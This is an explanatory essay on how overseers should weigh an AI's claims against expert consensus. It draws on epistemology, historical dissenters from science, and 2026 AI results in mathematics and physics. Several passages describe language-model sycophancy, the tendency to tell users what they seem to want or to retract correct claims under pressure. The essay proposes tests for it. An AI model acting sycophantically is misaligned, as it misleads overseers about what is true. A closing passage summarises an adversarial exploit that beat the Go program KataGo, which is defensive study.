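Lange proposes that users treat an artificial authority's output as a contributory reason. They would defer by default, but withhold or revisit that deference if the claim lies outside the system's validated domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that plausibly did not factor into the system's output.

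A contrarian claim meets the condition about a disagreeing authority unless the AI is far more reliable than the experts. Chess engines, for example, have consistently beaten the best human players for about two decades, so a spectator should believe an engine even if every grandmaster in the room disagrees with it about a move. An AI that predicts burst water mains may have no such record. If it has none, Lange's rule stops the overseer from simply adopting 90%, but it doesn't provide another number.

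Lange claims the account has three advantages. It keeps human experts in practice, because they have to watch for the four situations. It gives a reason for human oversight based on accuracy as well as morality, since someone has to notice when the AI is beyond its competence. And it explains why distrust of an unproven AI can be rational.

The argument for oversight seems the strongest of these. Preemptionists can explain distrust equally well, because they would defer only to a recognised authority. Keeping doctors skilled is valuable, but it isn't evidence about any particular diagnosis. Grundmann makes a similar point about two moral philosophers, one slightly more reliable than the other. Philosophy would suffer if the less reliable one always deferred, but that doesn't make deferring irrational.

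Lange concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities, though some clinically validated medical imaging systems come close. His picture of AI's abilities is dated, as it draws on a 2024 report that found AI still struggling with competition-level mathematics. His requirement of validation still applies, because an AI can become brilliant at mathematics without anyone having tested it on water mains.

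### Authority, instrument or adviser?

Other philosophers disagree about whether an AI can be an authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that it can have genuine expertise. They think a person and an AI system can together be an expert and an authority, but only if the person has successfully made the system their own. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that being a scientific instrument doesn't rule out being an expert.

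Testimony normally requires an intention to communicate, which current AIs probably lack. Rico Hauswald responds to such problems by revising the concept of authority to cover AIs. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) instead proposes keeping the existing concepts, modelling the AI *as if* it were a human witness, and then asking which conclusions still apply to the AI.

Lackey thinks people should always treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides. An adviser must be able to answer questions. She describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely on a competent colleague's word. The diagnosis is correct, but Matilda hasn't seen the scans and couldn't answer any questions about it. An overseer whose AI outputs only "90%" is in the same position as the patient, because they can't question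 the AI about its estimate.

Lackey suggests that laypeople who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell who explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. Language models can do well on all three whether or not their answers are right. An overseer who judged by these traits could prefer the AI to a terse engineer who knows the pipes.

Institutions have another reason not to defer outright. *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority* (Ward, 2016) argues that only a weak form of deference suits English courts, or any other setting where people can publicly justify relying on experts. A regulator that shuts a factory has to explain why, and an AI's estimate of 90% is a poor reason to give.

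### More evidence or better reasoning

How much to hand over also depends on what makes the AI better. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes a *database expert*, who has more evidence, from an *analyst expert*, who is better at judging what given evidence supports. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, draws a similar line between deferring to someone's information and deferring to their judgement. Let P be the overseer's credences and P′ the AI's. An overseer who defers to the AI on both counts adopts its credence in a claim H:

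P(H | the AI has credences P′) = P′(H)

If the overseer has extra information X, but still trusts the AI's judgement completely, they should adopt the credence that the AI would have given X:

P(H | the AI has credences P′) = P′(H | X)

In Elga's example, a man has been secretly seeding the clouds, and a weather forecaster who doesn't know this puts the chance of rain at 5%. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, but he should adopt whatever figure she would give if she knew about the seeding.

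When an overseer knows something that a human adviser doesn't, they often have to guess how it would change the adviser's estimate. With an AI, the overseer can add the missing information and ask again. Suppose the AI gives a water main a 90% chance of bursting, but the overseer knows that a crew lowered the pressure last week. If the AI's answer drops to 20% when it receives that fact, 20% is the figure to consider. The drop might also come from sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. To reduce that risk, the overseer can ask a fresh copy of the AI and state the fact neutrally.

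If the AI is a database expert, the disagreement should be temporary. The overseer can give the AI's extra data to the engineers and use their revised estimate, since nothing suggests that the AI reasons better than they do. If the AI is an analyst expert, sharing data won't help because everyone already has it, as in the refutation of ETH. The overseer then needs an argument that the experts can check, or evidence that the AI has judged similar questions well. If the AI has excellent data but poor judgement, like Elga's imagined forecaster who is well informed but dead drunk, the overseer should use its data and ignore its conclusions.

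Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. He would believe his weather forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

An overseer who wants to defer still has to choose between the AI and the experts. According to its abstract, *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* finds a tension between "using evidence to identify epistemic authorities and believing them on their authority".

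*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension that is sharpest for the overseer at the start, when they must weigh evidence about both sources before they can stop weighing evidence themselves.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Some of these are much weaker evidence when one of the rivals is an AI.

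Novices can seldom judge a technical argument directly, so Goldman suggests watching who rebuts whom. He is warier of speed and polish, which people can learn from coaching. An argument that someone can check is as valuable from an AI as from a human expert. But an overseer can learn nothing about an AI from its speed and polish, and little from even a full set of rebuttals, because a language model can produce a plausible reply to almost anything.

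**Agreement.** The numbers favour the experts, but Goldman warns of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If X already believes H, then Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

A second copy of the same AI may well fail this test, and so may an expert who took the consensus from a textbook. An expert who heard the claim from a colleague can pass it if they looked hard for flaws and found none. As with Babbage's witnesses, independent agreement can make up for weak judgement. Grundmann imagines 1,000 laypeople, each slightly better than chance, who independently reach the same answer to a calculation. Together they outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, 55 laypeople who independently agree would be enough if each is right 51% of the time.

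Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts certify people who have mastered their methods and accept what they consider the basic facts. Similarly, an AI's exam results show that it can give the field's answers to settled questions, but they are weak evidence of whether it is right when it rejects the field's answer.

**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange lists freedom from economic pressure as one of AI's attractions, but the company that trains an AI may profit from a spectacular result. The experts may have built careers on the consensus, and Goldman notes that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect. Evidence about interests is still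 useful if the overseer looks for it on both sides.

Goldman thinks **track records** may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't assess an expert's claims when they are made, but can often do so later. In 2001, only people with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. An overseer can likewise record an AI's predictions about water mains and check them after the winter. Of the five kinds of evidence, this one loses the least when applied to AI, though the cases that matter most are those in which the AI contradicted the experts.

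### Is the AI a peer?

Philosophers debate how much a person should change their mind when an equally good judge, an *epistemic peer*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Elga defends the *equal weight view*, on which the person should think the peer just as likely to be right. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races. If one of them were 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, that friend would become almost certain of having the better record without learning any of the results. Elga finds this absurd. An overseer makes the same mistake by siding with the experts in 200 unresolved disputes and then citing those disputes as 200 AI errors.

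Thomas Kelly's *right-reasons view*, as Elga describes it, allows whoever has evaluated the evidence correctly to keep their opinion when someone disagrees. A mathematician with a valid proof needn't lose confidence because a colleague misread it. Elga objects that even the better judge gets no evidence of being better just by comparing verdicts. An overseer would also find the view hard to apply, since they usually can't tell who evaluated the evidence correctly.

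If equal weight means averaging, the answer for one AI against many experts depends on how they are counted. Suppose the AI gives a claim a 90% probability and 99 experts each give it 3%. Counting all 100 separately gives an average of just under 4%, while counting the expert consensus as a single view gives 46.5%. Neither count is obviously right, because the experts may have influenced one another and the AI may have learned from their writings.

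Elga says the equal weight view doesn't generally call for averaging. In his refined version, the overseer sets aside the details of the dispute and asks how likely the AI would be to be right if they disagreed in these circumstances. Two parties are then peers if they are equally likely to be right when they disagree. The AI and the overseer who answered 100 questions were not peers, since the AI was right in 27 of their 34 disagreements. The same AI might be right in only a few of its disagreements with a whole field of experts.

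The circumstances of a disagreement can include how absurd each side finds the other's answer. In an example from David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first should be confident that the second is wrong, even if they are usually equally good at arithmetic. Elga agrees, but adds that this reason for confidence can disappear if the second friend finds $28 just as absurd and each has been wrong in about half of such disputes before. Experts who find an AI's claim absurd should therefore ask how often claims that struck them that way have turned out to be true. This almost never happens with restaurant bills, but it has now happened at least once to complexity theorists who were sure of ETH.

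## How often have human dissenters from expert consensus been right?

Nobody knows how often claims that struck experts as absurd have turned out to be true, because nobody keeps a list of such claims. People who argue about it mostly cite famous examples, such as handwashing in favor of the dissenters and cold fusion against them. These examples can't establish a rate, but they show why sensible experts have rejected true claims and how long they took to discover their mistake.

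### Dissenters who were right

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on roughly alternate days. Medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* (Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran, 2025) reports that in 1846 childbed fever killed 459 of 4,010 patients in the first clinic (11.4%) and 105 of 3,754 in the second (2.8%). **Ignaz Semmelweis**, an assistant physician, had a colleague who died after cutting his finger at an autopsy. Semmelweis saw that the man's body had the same internal damage as the dead women's. He concluded that doctors were carrying matter from corpses on their hands, and in May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848, the first full year of washing, mortality was 1.3% in both clinics.

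Other doctors first heard much weaker figures. A friend of Semmelweis published early results in December 1847, and Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson consider this a mistake in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (2025). The staff were not yet washing between patients, and one woman with an infected tumour had infected others, so mortality over the seven months of washing was still 3.04%. The reported rate for the five months before washing was also too low, at 5.6% instead of 7.8%, probably because of an error in the number of births. Professor Levy in Copenhagen replied that the drop was a statistical fluctuation, and that the trace of matter under a fingernail was too small to kill anyone.

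Levy's appeal to chance was reasonable. In 1841 the clinic's monthly mortality had ranged from 0.74% to 22.55%. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* shows that mortality had also fallen from 11.3% to 4.9% in the months before anyone washed with chlorine. Semmelweis could explain this fall, as the staff had seldom visited the morgue that winter. The failure to investigate further is harder to defend. A colleague proposed a commission to examine the data, but Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, protested, and the ministry intervened before the commission could start. Semmelweis didn't help his case, since he published the 1848 figures only in 1861. He died in 1865, and most of his profession accepted his view only with the germ theory of disease, about thirty years after the first washing.

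Some doctors acted sooner. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a medical notice from January 1852, called Semmelweis's evidence overwhelming. Lynøe and colleagues add that many clinicians adopted chlorine washing while rejecting the theory behind it. That was sensible, because chlorine was cheap and even a small chance that Semmelweis was right justified using it.

**Alfred Wegener**, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines, rocks and fossils of Africa and South America, and to traces of ancient ice sheets in places that are now hot. Geologists asked what could push a continent through the ocean floor. Wegener suggested tides and a force caused by the Earth's rotation, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both were far too weak.

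Jeffreys was right about that. Wegener's one direct test was also poor. It relied on longitude measurements that put Greenland's movement away from Europe at tens of metres a year, when the real rate is about two centimetres. It was therefore reasonable to doubt drift but not to reject it confidently, because the fossils still needed an explanation. The usual alternative, land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean, was physically doubtful too, since light continental rock shouldn't sink into the denser rock beneath it. Geologists accepted drift in the late 1960s, more than thirty years after Wegener died, once magnetic surveys had shown the sea floor spreading outward from mid-ocean ridges.

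In 1979 **Robin Warren**, a pathologist in Perth, saw spiral bacteria in a stomach biopsy. He and **Barry Marshall**, a trainee physician, then studied 100 patients and found the bacteria only in people with gastritis, including all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected the report Marshall submitted to its 1983 meeting, though it accepted 59 of the 67 submissions (Thagard 1997, *Ulcers and Bacteria I*).

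Most specialists blamed ulcers on acid and thought that bacteria couldn't survive it. The species that causes ulcers survives by making ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it. Still, the specialists had some evidence for their view. According to *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021), nobody could replicate the results of earlier researchers who had blamed other bacteria, and cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion did help patients. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, but his staining method couldn't reveal spiral bacteria, and a paper he cited had warned of this. Radomski and colleagues searched the literature of the preceding decade and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer's study, although historians usually blame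 him for ending it.

A low prior was therefore reasonable in 1983, and so was the suspicion that the bacteria merely settled in damaged tissue. Marshall tested this by swallowing a culture of them. *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders* (Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan, 2013) reports that he developed gastritis, as did another researcher, Morris. Gastritis is not an ulcer, however, so treatment trials were stronger evidence. Thagard reports that 90% of duodenal ulcers were cured once drugs had eradicated the bacteria, whereas acid-reducing drugs only brought relief. In 1994, eleven years after the society turned Marshall down, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics.

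In April 1982, **Dan Shechtman**, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, sent a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The resulting pattern had tenfold symmetry, which is mathematically impossible for a regularly repeating crystal. Colleagues suspected *twinning*, in which several ordinary crystals grow together and appear to have a forbidden symmetry. This was a good objection, but Shechtman had already looked for twins and found none. The head of his group gave him a textbook to read and later asked him to leave.

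Shechtman and three colleagues published the finding in November 1984, and other laboratories soon saw the same kind of pattern. The theorem was correct but didn't apply, because the atoms in his alloy were in an ordered arrangement that never repeats. The International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal in the early 1990s, about ten years after the discovery. An AI that seems to contradict a theorem may therefore have no counterexample or error in the proof to show, but in that case it should be able to name the assumption of the theorem that fails.

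### Dissenters who were wrong

Shechtman's most famous opponent was Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and who rejected quasicrystals until he died in 1994. Pauling was himself a dissenter in 1970, when he argued that large daily doses of vitamin C prevent colds. Most doctors thought the evidence was too thin. Later trials with more than 11,000 participants found that regular doses don't prevent colds in the general population, although they shorten adults' colds by about 8%.

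In 1976 Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C had lived more than four times as long as 1,000 similar patients from the hospital's past records. Critics replied that the two groups might have differed from the start, a serious weakness in any comparison with old records. In 1979 the Mayo Clinic reported that a randomised trial had found no benefit. Pauling blamed the patients' earlier chemotherapy. The clinic then ran a second trial with patients who had never had chemotherapy, and in 1985 it again reported no benefit. Pauling objected that these patients had stopped taking the vitamin too soon. Another of his complaints still has some force. Cameron had given part of the dose by drip, while the Mayo Clinic used only pills, and researchers are still testing the drip.

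**Peter Duesberg**, a Berkeley virologist who had done important work on cancer genes, argued in 1987 that HIV was harmless and that AIDS had other causes, chiefly recreational drugs. He pointed to real puzzles, such as why people fell ill years after infection and why researchers at the time could find the virus in only a small share of immune cells. But people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions were also getting AIDS, whether or not they used drugs. A 1995 study of British haemophilia patients found that, among those with severe haemophilia, the annual death rate stayed at 8 per 1,000 for patients without HIV but rose to 81 per 1,000 for patients with it. Duesberg blamed the infected patients' medical treatment and did not change his mind.

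In 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, put Duesberg on an advisory panel. Mbeki's government delayed supplying HIV drugs, and Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

On 23 March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two respected electrochemists, told a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. They had measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Physicists objected that ordinary fusion at that rate would have released enough neutrons to kill everyone in the room. The objection was strong, but laboratories around the world still tried the experiment. When the American Physical Society met on 1 May, groups from Caltech and elsewhere reported that they had found nothing, and most physicists stopped believing the claim. Fleischmann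 and Pons defended it for years. A team funded by Google tried again in the 2010s and also found no sign of fusion.

In September 2011 OPERA, a physics collaboration, reported that neutrinos sent 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in Italy seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The result was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it conflicted with relativity and with an earlier observation. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had reached Earth about three hours before its light, a lead that has a conventional explanation. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light.

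OPERA's physicists knew all this and had looked for a mistake for months before publishing the result as an anomaly for others to check, with no theory attached. Within months they found a badly connected fibre-optic cable that accounted for most of the effect, and in 2012 a neighbouring experiment measured a speed consistent with that of light. OPERA did not make a contrarian claim in the strict sense, because its members did not say that faster-than-light travel was likely. An AI can likewise report a surprising result and assign a low probability to its being real.

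### Why famous cases can't give a base rate

Four successes and four failures are not enough to estimate how often dissenters are right, because choosing different examples could give any other figure. A more serious problem is *survivorship bias*, which means judging a whole group by the members that remain in view. Suppose 1,000 researchers contradict their fields and 30 (3%) are right. If people remember half of those who were right and 1% of those who were wrong, they will remember 15 successes and about 10 failures. Someone who knew only the remembered cases would put the success rate at about 60%.

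A better estimate needs a sample chosen without knowing how the disputes would end. In medicine, Vinay Prasad and colleagues came fairly close in 2013. They reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice and 138 (38%) supported it. Researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, and journal editors like surprising results, so 40% is probably too high for medical practice in general. The articles also reported trials with new data, which are much stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

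The figure in climate science is very different. Rasmus Benestad and six colleagues tried to replicate 38 papers that rejected the consensus on human-caused warming, and published the results in *Theoretical and Applied Climatology*. One of the six, Katharine Hayhoe, wrote that every paper contained an error and that correcting it brought the results into line with the consensus (quoted by the World Economic Forum, 2017). Another, Nuccitelli, describes the typical faults in *Here's what happens when you try to replicate climate contrarian papers*. For example, a 2011 paper by Humlum and colleagues attributed climate changes to cycles of the moon and sun, but its model fitted only the 4,000 years of temperatures that the paper used and failed on the 6,000 earlier years that it left out.

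Finding none right out of 38 is compatible with the experts' 3%, so it doesn't prove that such dissenters are never right. If 3% of contrarian papers were sound, a random sample of 38 would contain no sound ones 31% of the time.

The sample wasn't random, either. Benestad, writing as "rasmus" in *Let's learn from mistakes* (2015), explains that the team picked the most visible contrarian papers and did not present the work as a statistical study. Several of the papers shared authors, so their errors were not independent. The team also knew which papers were contrarian and did not examine mainstream papers in the same way. Nuccitelli concedes that they would have found some errors in mainstream papers too.

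The economist Richard Tol, who reviewed an early version, commented under Benestad's post that 38 papers were too many to replicate and too few to show a pattern. Ross McKitrick, a co-author of one of the 38, also reviewed an early version unfavourably and later demanded that the journal retract the pages about his work, according to Benestad's *Anti-scientists* (2016). Both men had a stake in the argument, as did Benestad's team. The study is good evidence that the best-known contrarian papers in one field were weak, but it can't show how often dissenters in other fields are right.

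### Confidence without knowledge

In 2022, Nick Light and colleagues studied dissent among the general public using five surveys of American adults, which Dolan (2022) describes in *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest*. In the first two, 3,249 people each gave their opinion on one of seven subjects, such as vaccination, evolution or nuclear power, and rated their understanding of it from 1 to 7. They then answered 34 true-or-false questions about science in general. The people most opposed to the scientific consensus tended to rate their understanding highest and score lowest on the questions.

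In the third survey, 1,173 people could bet on scoring above average, and the strongest opponents of the consensus tended to win less money. This makes it less likely they were just boasting. The last two surveys, of 501 and 695 people, found a similar pattern for COVID-19 vaccines and for policies to slow the disease. Climate change was an exception, which the researchers could not explain.

Overconfidence may not be limited to opponents of science. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* links it to strong attitudes generally. In Brown University's *People who disagree with scientists often overestimate their own scientific knowledge* (2022), Light suggests that people who think they already know a lot have little reason to learn more. Light's team chose subjects on which the scientific consensus is firm and assumed it was correct,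 so their surveys can't measure how often dissenters are right.

A similar quiz can identify dissenters who lack basic knowledge, but Pauling, Duesberg and Fleischmann would all have passed it. A current AI system would pass too, because it can answer textbook questions in almost any field.

### What observers could have seen at the time

| Dissenter | Made new measurements? | What others found | Response to contrary evidence |
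|---|---|---|---|
| Semmelweis | Yes | Mostly negative replies at first | Extended the washing, and deaths fell further |
| Wegener | Very few | Nothing decisive for decades | Kept the theory without a workable mechanism |
| Marshall and Warren | Yes | The same bacteria, and cures | Ran further experiments |
| Shechtman | Yes | The same kind of pattern | Tested for twinning |
| Pauling (cancer) | A comparison with old records | No benefit in two trials | Blamed the trials |
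| Duesberg | No | Deaths that tracked HIV | Blamed the treatment |
| Fleischmann and Pons | Yes | Mostly no effect | Defended the claim |
| OPERA | Yes | An ordinary speed | Found the fault and accepted it |

Having new measurements doesn't reliably distinguish dissenters who were right from those who were wrong. The cold fusion and OPERA claims were based on new measurements, while Wegener relied almost entirely on other people's observations. Personality is no better a guide. Good Morning America quotes Walter Peterson, one of the doctors who doubted Marshall, as saying that Marshall "came across as a zealot".

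Checkable predictions are more useful, but only if the dissenter accepts the result. Pauling's explanation for the first Mayo trial was respectable because it implied that patients without chemotherapy would benefit. When they didn't, he found another explanation. Semmelweis also revised his theory after a setback, adding that living patients could be a source of infection too. His revision led to a new rule, washing between patients, and mortality fell from 3% to 1.3%. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that healthy research programmes change their theories in ways that correctly predict something new, while failing ones change them only to explain away bad results.

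The best sign in the table that a dissenter is right is replication by people who expect to find nothing. None of the four failures had such a replication, and two of the successes had one within about ten years. But an early lack of replication means little. The first replies to Semmelweis were mostly negative, and for decades nobody could test Wegener's idea properly. An overseer who demanded replication before changing their mind at all would have been wrong about both for a long time. Responding well to contrary evidence doesn't prove a dissenter right either, since the OPERA team did this better than almost anyone else in the table and its result was wrong.

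### Which signs carry over to an AI

Semmelweis lost his post and Shechtman lost his place in a research group. People who risk such consequences to dissent probably believe what they are saying. They can still be wrong, as Duesberg was, and his reputation suffered badly too. But the risk limits the number of contrarian claims, because few people will endanger a career for a hunch. An AI has no career to lose and can produce a thousand such claims in an afternoon.

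Checking every claim may not be worthwhile. In the water main example, digging up a main costs €10,000 and saves €200,000 if the main is failing. If an AI predicts 1,000 bursts and only 3% of its predictions are right, digging up every main will cost €10 million and save €6 million. If 10% are right, it will save €20 million. An overseer can improve the odds by asking the AI to rank its claims by confidence and digging first at the top of the list. If the top 50 claims are right no more often than the rest, the ranking doesn't help and the overseer can stop.

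An AI that only reads the literature is in the same position as Wegener and Duesberg, who both reinterpreted what others had observed. An AI that runs experiments can make its own measurements, but its instruments can fail, as OPERA's cable did. Predictions and replication can test an AI's claims in almost the same way as a human dissenter's. The overseer can write down in advance what the AI and the experts each expect to find, and have a sceptical engineer, rather than a second copy of the AI, check the result.

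An AI's change of mind is harder to interpret than a human dissenter's. Pauling and Fleischmann had staked their reputations on their claims, so a retraction from either would have been strong evidence against his theory. An AI loses nothing by retracting, and sycophancy may lead it to abandon a correct claim because the overseer sounds doubtful. The overseer can test for this by raising both a weak objection and a strong one. If the AI retracts equally fast after both, its retractions are no better evidence than its claims.

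## What happened when AI systems contradicted mathematicians and scientists?

When AI systems contradicted mathematicians in 2026, people usually found out who was right within days or weeks, because the AI supplied a proof or a counterexample they could check. By comparison, geologists took more than half a century to find out that Wegener was right about continental drift. Because the AI cases are so recent, many specialists also wrote down what they had believed and how they reacted.

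### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points with unit spacing has *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing has almost 2*n*. Erdős found that a square grid with a carefully chosen spacing has more, about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) for some constant *c*. This grows only slightly faster than *n*, because the exponent falls toward 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

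Most experts agreed with him. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Noga Alon writes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Timothy Gowers, who had thought about it a little, recalls thinking the conjecture was unlikely to be false and says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. One of his reasons was that Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved a related conjecture that this one implies, which is weak support because a false statement can imply a true one.

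In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced these with the integers of larger and larger number systems and projected them onto the plane. The resulting sets have at least *n*^(1+ε) unit distances for one fixed ε, however large *n* becomes. In the simplified proof by Alon and his co-authors, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. At that value, *n*^ε doesn't reach 2 until *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, so nobody could have noticed this construction's advantage by testing arrangements on a computer.

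OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check the proof, and he says he was soon convinced. He and eight other mathematicians then wrote a shorter version, a few pages long. One of them, Victor Wang, thinks the checking went smoothly partly because the argument was so short, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one in detail. According to a mathematician quoted on skybrian-links, by 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had also guided ChatGPT to write a complete version in the proof checker Lean.

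Some people had tried nearly the right approach. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He thought of using larger ones but found them "very scary" to work with. Will Sawin explains why a mathematician might have given up early. The natural generalization of Erdős's grid uses one fixed number system, and it gives exactly Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks. Someone who tried it would reasonably have concluded that changing the number system didn't help.

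### The Jacobian conjecture and the exponential time hypothesis

In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near a point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map sends nearby points to different places. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place. Specialists had never agreed about this as much as they had about unit distances, and the problem was notorious for announced proofs that turned out to be wrong.

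On Sunday 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, posted a counterexample that an AI model had found. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it maps three different points to the same point. The London mathematician Kevin Buzzard said someone had already checked it in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, was pleased. "One can check out that it's correct," he said, but he would have liked to be able to explain why.

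The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) took longer to check. It is the conjecture that, for some fixed δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT puzzle with *n* variables in 2^(δ*n*) steps. A refutation must show that for every ε > 0, however small, some algorithm can solve them all in about 2^(ε*n*) steps. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced such proofs on 26 October. According to *ETH Is Dead* (Hermes, 2026), OpenAI's proof is 67 pages long.

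OpenAI released a Lean version with the manuscript, and Cook notes that Shiva Kintali posted a simplified proof the same day. Specialists were still reading when *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) appeared on 7 November. An overseer already had good reason to believe the result before they finished, because two companies' systems had reached it separately and a person had reworked one of the arguments.

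### Gluons and wrong answer keys

In physics the disagreements have been less dramatic. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and each has a positive or negative *helicity*, depending on which way it spins relative to its motion. Physicists use a quantity called an amplitude to calculate how likely gluons are to scatter. They had long assumed that, at the simplest level of approximation, the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon has negative helicity and the rest have positive.

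In February 2026 a group of physicists working with OpenAI showed that there are exceptions. The usual argument is sound when the gluons' momenta point in sufficiently general directions, but it fails for certain special alignments. These occur only with complex-valued momenta or in a spacetime with two time dimensions, so the result doesn't change predictions for ordinary collisions. The theorem that seemed to forbid Shechtman's crystal was also sound but didn't cover every case.

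In this case, the physicists and the AI challenged the consensus together. The physicists had worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their expressions and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, which another OpenAI model then proved. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Zulip Chat Archive (2026), the formula also passed an analytical check against the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method for building large amplitudes from smaller ones. Lean users in that discussion pointed out that a Lean version would first require formalizing a good deal of particle physics.

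*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems more broadly, on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and none had an answer that could easily be guessed. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3. The graders had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, the specialists' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra's.

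That is impressive, but one specialist's unpublished calculation is much easier to overturn than the settled view of a field. A review prompted by disagreement also can't catch a mistake that the specialist and the AI share. They are unlikely to make the same mistake when the answers are this hard to guess, though some of the specialists had used AI tools themselves. Astra was also wrong in some of its disagreements. Without web access, it failed on four problems, including two solvable problems that it rejected as impossible.

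### Confident claims that were wrong

In October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published. Weil deleted the post. A proof checker would not have caught the mistake, because the theorems were true and the error was in calling the solutions new. Bloom could correct it quickly because he knew the literature and the list.

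Retraction Watch reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026, and that the other two relied on the same faulty construction. The three were 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but that figure counts only those in which someone found a fatal error within a day, so the true error rate could be considerably higher. The case also shows how errors can spread among an AI's results. If an AI builds twenty papers on one lemma, an error in the lemma would undermine all twenty.

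The best-documented case of confident machine error comes from the board game Go, in which programs had been far better than any human since about 2017. A team that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest programs. In results from 2023, the opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it did not play well by ordinary standards. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until the stones could no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

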